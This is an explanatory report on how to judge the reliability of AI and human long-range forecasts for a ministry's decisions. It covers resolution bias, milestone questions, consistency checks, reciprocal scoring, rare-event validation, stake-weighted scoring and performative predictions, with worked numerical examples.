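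When questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, those that resolve early mostly resolve Yes, so an early track record can make a sound forecast of 30% look bad, as in the example of questions due by 2030. A fairer check also counts the questions that are still open. Suppose a system gives 30% to each of 100 events that could happen at any time in the next five years. If the risk is constant over time, about 13% of them should happen within two years (1 − 0.7^(2/5)). If 13 do, the results match the forecasts so far, even though the system's Brier score on those 13 questions alone is 0.49.

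This check assumes that the risk stays constant over time, which was not part of the system's forecast. The official can avoid this assumption by asking the system at the start for the probability that the event will happen by the end of each year.

Scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed also removes this bias, but the record will still contain too many short questions. Suppose a system answers equal numbers of one-month, one-year and five-year questions, and will eventually score 0.10, 0.16 and 0.24 on them. After 13 months its average will be 0.13, although its final average will be 0.167. None of the five-year questions, which the ministry cares about most, will have been scored yet.

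### Twenty-five years of human forecasts

Some of the few scored forecasts that reach decades ahead were made by people. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change or regions would secede. Some forecasters specialised in the topic, and the others were well-educated generalists.

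| Topic | Years ahead | Events that happened | Brier score of a constant base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

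The constant forecast had an unfair advantage because it used the share of events that actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists on nuclear weapons still beat it easily over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Specialists on borders did no better than the others.

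Errors grew with time, but part of that growth doesn't reflect any loss of foresight. More events happen in 25 years than in five, which moves the base rate closer to 50% and raises the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula. Skill scores allow for this. Against the constant forecast, the nuclear specialists had a skill of about 0.67 at ten years and 0.5 at 25. On borders, skill was about a third at five and ten years but only 0.12 at 25. (These figures come from rounded scores, so they are approximate.)

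The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. All the nuclear weapons questions that resolved Yes concern India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. But the significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as separate observations. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that sceptics can attribute the result to easy questions in a calm period. The study does refute the claim that nobody can forecast world politics 25 years ahead.

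### Extending accuracy from short horizons

A developer without decades of data can measure accuracy at short horizons, fit a curve and extend it. This rewards a system for being accurate soon, and works only if its accuracy declines in the way the curve assumes. Tetlock and colleagues used a curve of the form

Brier score at t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

where α and β are positive numbers chosen to fit the data. The score is 0 at the start and rises with time. A curve through the nuclear specialists' scores at 5 and 25 years has a β of about 0.59. It also matches their ten-year score of 0.03, and it reaches about 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100.

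The choice of curve matters more as the extension gets longer. Tetlock and colleagues' curve eventually approaches 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. A calibrated forecaster whose knowledge fades should instead approach the score for always forecasting the base rate, and that score is never above 0.25.

An AI system's data would usually cover only months, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a system scores 0.10 at one month and 0.14 at six months. Three curves fit both scores exactly but give different estimates for five years. A straight line reaches 0.57, far worse than always saying 50%. A line drawn against the logarithm of time reaches 0.19, and Tetlock and colleagues' curve reaches 0.21.

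Accuracy also declines faster on some topics than on others. In the human study, the Brier score rose 2.5 times as fast per year on borders as on nuclear weapons. The ministry would need a curve fitted to pathogen forecasts, because one fitted to election or petrol-price forecasts may have the wrong slope.

How a system was trained matters as well. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search a news archive and forecast events. For each of 1,028 events, the model made forecasts on several dates before the outcome, 3,965 in all, and earned a reward based on the Brier score of each. A comparison version trained on only one date per event. On new events, the first version scored 0.626 and the comparison version 0.668. (These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they can be as high as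 2.)

The version with more dates had an advantage of 0.017 for forecasts within three days of the outcome, 0.035 at three to seven days, 0.051 at one to two weeks and 0.072 beyond two weeks. These differences don't show how quickly either version's accuracy declines. But the gap widens with the horizon even though both versions share the same underlying model, so an accuracy curve fitted to one would be wrong for the other. The version with more dates also had nearly four times as many different forecasting tasks to learn from, which may explain part of its advantage.

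Ye and colleagues also separated finding evidence from using it. When both models were given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Articles that the trained model had found improved readers' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. This is mildly encouraging for questions that take years to resolve, where the decisive article doesn't exist yet and a forecaster has to make good use of weak evidence. However, all the training forecasts fell within seven months, so the experiment provides no evidence about forecasts years ahead.

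### Intermediate questions

The official can also ask about earlier events that bear on the long question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, recommends this for forecasts of artificial general intelligence. It defines the term mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. People who forecast when such AI will arrive have no resolved forecasts to check their calibration against. The report proposes tournaments on intermediate milestones. It also suggests events that should prompt planners to revise their assumptions, such as an AI system completing, on its own, a software project that takes several weeks.

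The long forecast and the intermediate one have to fit together. If L is the long-term event and M the milestone, then

P(L) = P(M) × P(L if M) + (1 − P(M)) × P(L if not M).

Suppose the ministry's milestone is that the pathogen spreads between people in two countries within a year. The system gives this a 20% chance, and puts the chance of a pandemic within five years at 55% if the milestone is reached and 5% if it isn't. The overall chance of a pandemic is then 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 15%, which matches the system's original forecast. After a year, the official can score the 20% forecast and check whether the system's pandemic forecast has moved to 55% or 5%, as its earlier forecasts implied.

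Even a good milestone settles only part of the question. If the system's probabilities are right, its expected Brier score on the pandemic question is 0.1275 before the milestone resolves and 0.0875 afterwards, so about two-thirds of the uncertainty remains. Resolving the milestone also doesn't test the system's estimates that a pandemic has a 55% chance if the milestone occurs and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the true chance after the milestone is 20% rather than 55%, the original forecast should have been 8% rather than 15%, and a perfect record on milestones would not reveal the error.

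Tetlock and colleagues give an example of how a milestone can favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose that in 1997 one forecaster gave the North Korean regime a 20% chance of surviving ten years and, if it survived, a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power. Another gave it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20% chance of becoming a nuclear power. Both would have put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea at 18%, but for opposite reasons.

 

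The regime survived and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. On survival, the first forecaster would have had a Brier score of 0.64 and the second 0.01. On the bomb, given survival, the scores would have been reversed. An official who chose between them by their scores on the survival milestone would have picked the second, who was badly wrong about the bomb.

### The existential-risk tournament

A tournament on threats to humanity tests whether accuracy on near-term questions helps settle disputes about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

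The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.955 and 0.835. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. A general tendency among experts to expect fast change would explain both results, because it improves forecasts only on subjects where change is fast.

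The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's mind. Participants' near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the official can't settle the dispute by siding with whoever was more accurate up to 2025.

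The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. The study also compares these scores with people's opinions about distant risks, because the accuracy of those opinions is still unknown. When more questions resolve in 2030, researchers can compare accuracy over about three years with accuracy over eight.

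Tetlock and colleagues had the same difficulty with forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. But for the next 100 years the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group scored better on the ten-year question would hardly change the 100-year forecast.

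### Consistency checks

A tester can check today whether a system's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose the system gives a 15% chance of a pandemic within five years and, when asked separately, an 80% chance of no pandemic. If it had to sell bets at those prices, a bettor could pay 15 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a pandemic and 80 cents for one worth $1 if there isn't. The bettor would spend 95 cents and collect $1 whatever happened, so the system would lose 5 cents.

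Paleka and colleagues turn this into a measure based on the log score. Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its opposite. The bettor replaces them with r and 1 − r, and earns the resulting improvement in the log score on the two questions. This is 2 ln r − ln(a(1 − b)) if the event happens and 2 ln(1 − r) − ln(b(1 − a)) if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is greatest when these are equal, which gives

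profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a))).

For forecasts of 15% and 80%, the best r is 17.4% and the profit is 0.004. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 50% and 60%. A gap of a given size yields more profit when the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 1% and 95% add up to only 4 points less than 100%, but they yield a profit of 0.016, enough to fail the check.

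The researchers applied ten such checks to forecasters built on models from 2024, then compared the forecasters' failures with their Brier scores on resolved questions. A positive correlation in this table means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Correlation, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation, questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
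| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The consistency check on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy well, but some other checks hardly did. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the pattern. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The study covered few forecasters, and its questions resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, but it is still a hypothesis that consistency tracks accuracy over several years.

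Consistency can stop being a sign of accuracy once developers try to improve it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove any profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies between them. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question also passes seven of the ten checks.

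Training on real outcomes has given mixed results. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) trained a small model, OpenForecaster, on about 50,000 questions written from news articles. Its inconsistency on questions about the years up to 2028 fell by 44% on the betting measure and by 19% on a statistical one, and it became more accurate on the researchers' own short-term test. But when Ye and colleagues applied the training method to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on one benchmark and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another. They suggest that the method works less well when a model must find its own evidence, because it trains the model on articles already selected for it.

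Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, reported improving both the consistency and the accuracy of forecasts. For each ForecastBench question, they generated related questions, such as its opposite or a version with a higher threshold, and had a system based on GPT-5.1 answer them all. A second model then read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revised the forecasts as a set. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

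Without the written reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Simply averaging ten runs of the original system improved the score by 6.6%. Another language model, with no special training, made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4.0% less accurate. The trained second model had learned from past outcomes as well as from consistency, and nobody has such outcomes yet for this system's five-year forecasts. The search tool also relied on date filters, which can let later information through.

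Long forecasts can also be checked for consistency with shorter ones. If the chance of a pandemic is 15% over five years and the risk stays constant, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.85² = 28%. Forecasting 15% for both periods implies that the first pandemic cannot begin in the second five years. In the human study, the nuclear specialists' longer forecasts were the closest to this compounding rule, and the specialists were also the more accurate group. But the link between expertise and following the rule was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

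A coherent forecaster can still be wrong. In the ministry's example, the system's two answers imply a 15% and a 20% chance of a pandemic. Replacing both with 17.5% improves the average Brier score by 0.0006, whatever happens. If the true probability is 5%, the remaining error adds 0.0156 to the expected score, 25 times the size of that improvement. Consistency checks can reveal that at least one of a system's forecasts must be wrong, but passing the checks is only weak evidence that any forecast is right.

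### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasts can also be scored against other forecasters' judgment instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to try to forecast the event accurately. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range risks.

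In June 2021, researchers tested whether rewarding forecasters for matching a panel of superforecasters worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy. They used ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, and randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the panel, and the third was entered in a prize lottery. The median standardised errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively (lower is better), so the first two groups were about equally accurate. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did somewhat better than the matching group, at −0.61 against −0.51 (p = 0.03).

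The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as scoring against real outcomes. But the method rewards agreement equally whether the shared forecast is right or wrong. The superforecasters had good evidence to agree on for the short-term questions, so the experiment could not show that panels are right about distant events.

Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They win if they all carelessly answer zero, just as they would if they all researched the question and answered 500 million. Having at least one forecaster who always works hard can rule out the careless answer, provided the others know this and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same figure.

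Honest disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a pandemic is 15% but expects the other team to say 5%. If the forecaster cares only about the prize, the best report is 5%. If the forecaster also cares about the truth, but gives the prize three times as much weight, the best report is 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 5% = 7.5%. A forecaster who has information that nobody else has is similarly tempted to leave it out of the report. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. But the target is the team's median, so whoever finds the information must also persuade the others.

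The choice of panel can also determine which forecasts score well. In the existential-risk tournament, a forecaster rewarded for matching the specialists would have had to give higher risk estimates than one rewarded for matching the superforecasters. Panels of AI systems have the further weakness that their members can share mistakes. Two copies of one model would predict each other almost perfectly, even when both were wrong, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

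A self-resolving market pays traders according to a later price or a final trader's forecast, so it doesn't have to wait for the event. In a market on whether a pandemic will occur, someone who buys at 15 cents gains 10 cents if the market settles at 25, whether or not the pandemic occurs. Traders therefore profit by predicting what later traders will believe, and trading on a rumour can be as profitable as trading on a fact if everyone expects others to accept the rumour. Closing the market at a random time makes the final price harder to manipulate, but the payment still depends only on what traders believe.

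### Models that know only the past

A developer could instead train a model only on text from before 1998 and ask it the questions that Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters faced in 1997. The developer could score its 25-year forecasts at once, since the outcomes are already known. Unlike the other substitutes, this would use real outcomes to reward foresight over the full period.

The test would work only if the training data contained no later text, including new editions of old books and misdated web pages. The developers would also know how history turned out, and could unintentionally favour designs or questions that suit it. The outcomes of many long-range questions would share the same few causes, such as the end of the Cold War, so even thousands of questions might provide little independent evidence.

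The tested model would also differ from the one the ministry wants to use. For a five-year test that ends in December 2026, its training text would have to stop in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. A good score would support the general method of building forecasters from text, but the ministry's system was trained on far more text and probably with different methods.

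## Relying on a forecast when rare and grave outcomes matter

The ministry's 15% forecast for a pandemic is high enough to check in principle, since 40 comparable questions, if they existed, should produce about six Yes answers. Many grave risks are much rarer, and a system can be wrong about their probability by a factor of 100 with almost no effect on its average score.

Suppose the ministry asks how likely a particular laboratory is to accidentally release a dangerous pathogen within a year. The true chance is 1%, but the system's forecast is 0.01%. A release would cost $1 billion, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs $1 million. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of a release is above $1 million / $1 billion = 0.1%.

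| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 0.0099 | −0.056 | Take the precaution | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0100 | −0.092 | Do nothing | 10,000 |

The error reverses the right decision and makes it ten times as expensive, but it adds only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the expected Brier score. Saying 51% for the toss of a fair coin would add just as much. The log score is more sensitive. The expected penalty is

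0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036,

which is what a forecaster would lose by saying 63% for the coin. Neither score depends on the costs. If the precaution cost 20,000, the threshold would be 2%, both forecasts would lead to the same decision, and the error would do no harm.

### Why a good average can hide the error

Skill at predicting rare events has little effect on a score averaged over many questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test, in which lower scores are better, with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups, scores about 0.1 and ranks higher.

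A short record may even favour the worse forecaster. Until the first release, a system that gives a chance of 0.01% scores better under both rules than one that correctly gives 1%. If the ministry scores 100 independent laboratories for a year, there is a 37% chance that none has a release. Wrong rulings also make the record harder to interpret, because if 1% of them are wrong, even events with a true chance of 0.01% will be recorded as happening about 1% of the time.

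Scoring at a single threshold can also miss errors about extreme values. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable language models were worse at forecasting the highest plausible values in series that grow fast and then change course. The tests included 35 measles seasons from before vaccination. The more capable models detected growth better and raised their upper estimates, which helped when growth continued but hurt in the more common cases where it didn't. The study recommends scoring forecasts at several high thresholds as well as the usual one.

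### The rule of three

Suppose a disaster has probability p in each of n independent cases. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A record of n cases without a disaster therefore shows only that p is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication.

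To support the system's figure of 0.01%, the ministry would need about 30,000 laboratory-years without a release. Far fewer could expose a gross error. If the true chance is 1%, there is a 95% chance of at least one release in 300 laboratory-years, compared with only 3% if the system's figure is right. Laboratories that share a design or a regulator provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, as do linked questions in any sample.

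The rule fails altogether for disasters that would leave nobody to keep the record. Anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinction in it, however high the risk has been.

Evidence from outside the record can lower the limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. If doctors initially expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, Bayes' rule gives a limit of 0.11% and an average estimate of 0.022%.

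These figures depend heavily on the shape of the prior. Winkler and colleagues' prior puts much of its weight on risks very close to zero. A prior with the same average of 0.15%, but spread more evenly over small risks, would give a limit of 0.36% and an average estimate of 0.12%. The doctors can't tell from 167 patients which prior is right, so they need some other reason for their choice.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit in a decision as if it were the best estimate. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule-of-three limit for false positives, and 5.3% with the average estimate. The cautious figure for the test's error rate therefore made her illness look less likely.

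### What reliability engineers found

Engineers faced the same problem when aircraft began to depend on software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a standard for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if a program runs for some period without failing, and the tester has no other evidence, there is only an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, a program must therefore first run without failure for a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

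Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait for the first failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. They would expect to wait over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli found that the wait can be much shorter for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. A system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it would need only 16 days. AI forecasters also produce predictions quickly, but the ministry still has to wait for the outcomes before it can score them.

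Prior evidence has to be very strong to make up for the missing tests. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, and a tester wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. With one plausible form of prior belief, the tester must have given it a 46% chance before the test began. A good record with similar products supports only modest claims. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known, the next has an 11/12 chance of succeeding.

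Some tiny probabilities do have good support. People can calculate a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery because they know how the draw works. The ministry may be able to divide a release into steps and test each one. If the inner seal fails in 1% of years, and the outer filter fails in 1% of the cases when the seal does, the chance of a release in a given year is 0.01%. Supporting each 1% figure takes about 300 cases without a failure, while supporting the 0.01% figure directly would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without a release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities to estimate how often a language model will produce a rare harmful output, though there the tester can generate as many outputs as the budget allows.

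If a seal and a filter each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a release, which requires both to fail, is 0.01% only if the filter's 1% still holds when the seal has already failed. If half of all seal failures come from power cuts that also disable the filter, the chance of a release is about 0.5%, or 50 times higher. The same problem occurs in software. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for every team.

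The ministry could also check the forecast by using minor leaks to estimate the chance of a major one, but this works only if the same causes produce both. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the worst result on queries nobody has tested.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the simulation might be unrealistic, or the software that marked the answers might be wrong. They said that no single numerical limit applies to every system, because the limit depends on the evidence available.

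### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A system may support its 0.01% with a detailed argument instead of a long record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of a disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

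In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds one in a million, which is nearly all of the reader's estimate and should make it about 1,000 times the report's.

In the laboratory case, suppose the official thinks there is a 5% chance that the system's reasoning is badly flawed. If it is, the official would use the accident rate at similar laboratories instead, say 4% a year. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.21%, which is above the threshold of 0.1%, so the ministry should take the precaution. It doesn't need to know the accident rate precisely, because any rate above about 1.8% leads to the same decision.

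Serious errors are common even in careful work, so a 5% suspicion may not be as harsh as it seems. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also calculate that hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. A safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, had about 30 steps and calculated a risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it calculated. The collider had run for five years before other researchers found a real flaw. The risk was still very low after the flaw was corrected, so a mistaken argument doesn't imply a dangerous collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific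 Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole created at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall probability.

A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower, but a forecast of 0.01% can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points and could rise by far more. The adjustment matters much less for moderate forecasts. With the same 5% chance of a mistake and 4% fallback, a forecast of 15% would become 14.5%.

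Another objection is that the argument would forbid almost everything, since no proof of safety is certain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that worse disasters justify precautions at lower probabilities, responds to a similar complaint by saying that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny, but this answers the complaint only for AI. Ord and colleagues reply that an act such as dropping a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. Estimating P(X if not A) is a harder problem, and they admit that nobody has much idea of its value for the Large Hadron Collider. The laboratory question is easier because similar laboratories provide a base rate.

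A second, independent argument can reduce the risk of error. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time. If the chance of a release in that case is still taken to be 4%, the overall chance falls to 0.02%, and the precaution is no longer worth its cost. But two AI systems built on the same model may make the same mistakes. If the second argument is flawed half the time when the first is, the overall chance is 0.11%, just high enough that the precaution is still worth its cost.

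### Judging forecasters by disasters

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. When an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors accused six scientists of failing to warn the public. A court convicted them of manslaughter, but Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) measured how much judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes favours alarmists. Testing weather models only on record-breaking days creates the same bias.

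In one simulation, the quantity being forecast had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster used all the available information, another always predicted the average, and a third, an alarmist, added 2.5 to the first forecaster's predictions.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
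| Alarmist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The alarmist scored by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. A similar reversal occurred in real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall score did worse than the simplest model when Lerch and colleagues counted only the most extreme tenth or so of quarters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in a shop that questions its sales forecast only when the strawberries sell out by midday. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low on those days.

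Giving disasters extra weight after they happen has a similar effect. If a disaster counts w times as much as a non-disaster, a forecaster who believes q gets the best expected Brier score by reporting

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 100, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance of happening should report 50%. An evaluator can safely group questions by forecast, for example by checking every forecast above 5%, but should not select them by outcome.

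### Weighting by stakes in advance

The remedy is to fix each question's weight before anyone knows the outcome, and to apply it whether or not the disaster happens. If question i has weight w_i, the score is

Σ w_i(p_i − y_i)² / Σ w_i.

A ministry can give a laboratory question 100 times the weight of a sports question, so that good sports forecasts no longer hide bad laboratory ones. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, because the weight multiplies the penalty equally whether or not the event happens. Among the laboratory questions, however, the expected difference in score between saying 1% and 0.01% is still 0.0001.

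The ministry can bring out that difference by charging each forecaster what the ministry would have paid if it had followed the forecast. A forecast above 0.1% costs 1,000 whatever happens. A lower one costs nothing if there is no release and 1,000,000 if there is one. The expected costs are the 1,000 and 10,000 in the first table. This score is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 0.2% and 90% lead to the same decision, so the ministry should use it alongside an ordinary score.

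For numerical forecasts, such as hospital admissions, an evaluator can calculate a weighted score by adding up the Brier scores at every threshold in the range that matters. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the informed forecaster again had the best weighted score, 0.018, compared with 0.019 for the forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution and 0.575 for the alarmist. But weighting adds no evidence, and in further simulations the weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast. When no outcome exceeded the threshold, whichever forecast gave extreme values the lower probability got the better weighted score.

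### Working back from the decision

The official should first calculate the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. If the precaution costs C and reduces a loss of L by a share r, that threshold is C/(rL). A laboratory precaution that prevented only half the loss would have a threshold of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. When the loss is hard to price, the official can try a range. For the fully effective precaution, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.01% as the loss rises from 100,000 to 10,000,000.

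The official should then look in the record for forecasts near the threshold on comparable questions. If the system has never gone below 2%, its record gives no direct evidence of whether it can tell 0.01% from 1%. If it has, the number of cases matters. About 3,000 laboratory-years without a release would put the 95% upper limit at 0.1%, and a single release would raise the requirement to about 4,700. The decision depends on the average estimate, which takes fewer cases to lower. An official who initially considered every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely would reach an average of 0.1% after about 1,000 laboratory-years without a release.

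Few ministries will have that many cases, so the official will usually need other evidence, such as tests of each safety barrier, records of minor leaks, or a separate analysis by people who don't rely on the same model. That evidence has to be good, because if the risk is either 0.01% or 1%, a one-in-eleven chance that it is 1% is enough to justify the precaution.

If the doubt remains, the ministry can take the precaution or change the situation so that less depends on the forecast. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence is. Plants that need a lower risk must add separate safety mechanisms. The ministry could similarly set a floor for AI forecasts, say 0.5% for any laboratory without its own safety evidence, and require a second barrier wherever that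 floor is above the threshold.

Suppose that preparing for a pandemic would cost $100 million and would save $2 billion if one came. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic is above 5%, and the system's forecast is 15%. The decision to prepare would be wrong only if such events happen less than a third as often as the system predicts. The official can look for errors of that size in the system's forecasts of 5% to 20% on other health questions, although those questions may not be comparable with this one.

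## Using forecasts to choose actions

Comparing the system's 15% with a threshold of 5% assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the chance of a pandemic. That may be false once people act on published forecasts, because their actions can change that chance. The ministry also has to compare its options, but it will see the outcome of only the one it chooses.

### Forecasts that change the event

Researchers call a prediction performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, and savers who read it become more likely to withdraw their money. Say that when the system announces a probability p, the true chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it is still correct after people have read it. Here p must equal 0.1 + 0.8p, so the only self-consistent forecast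 is 50%.

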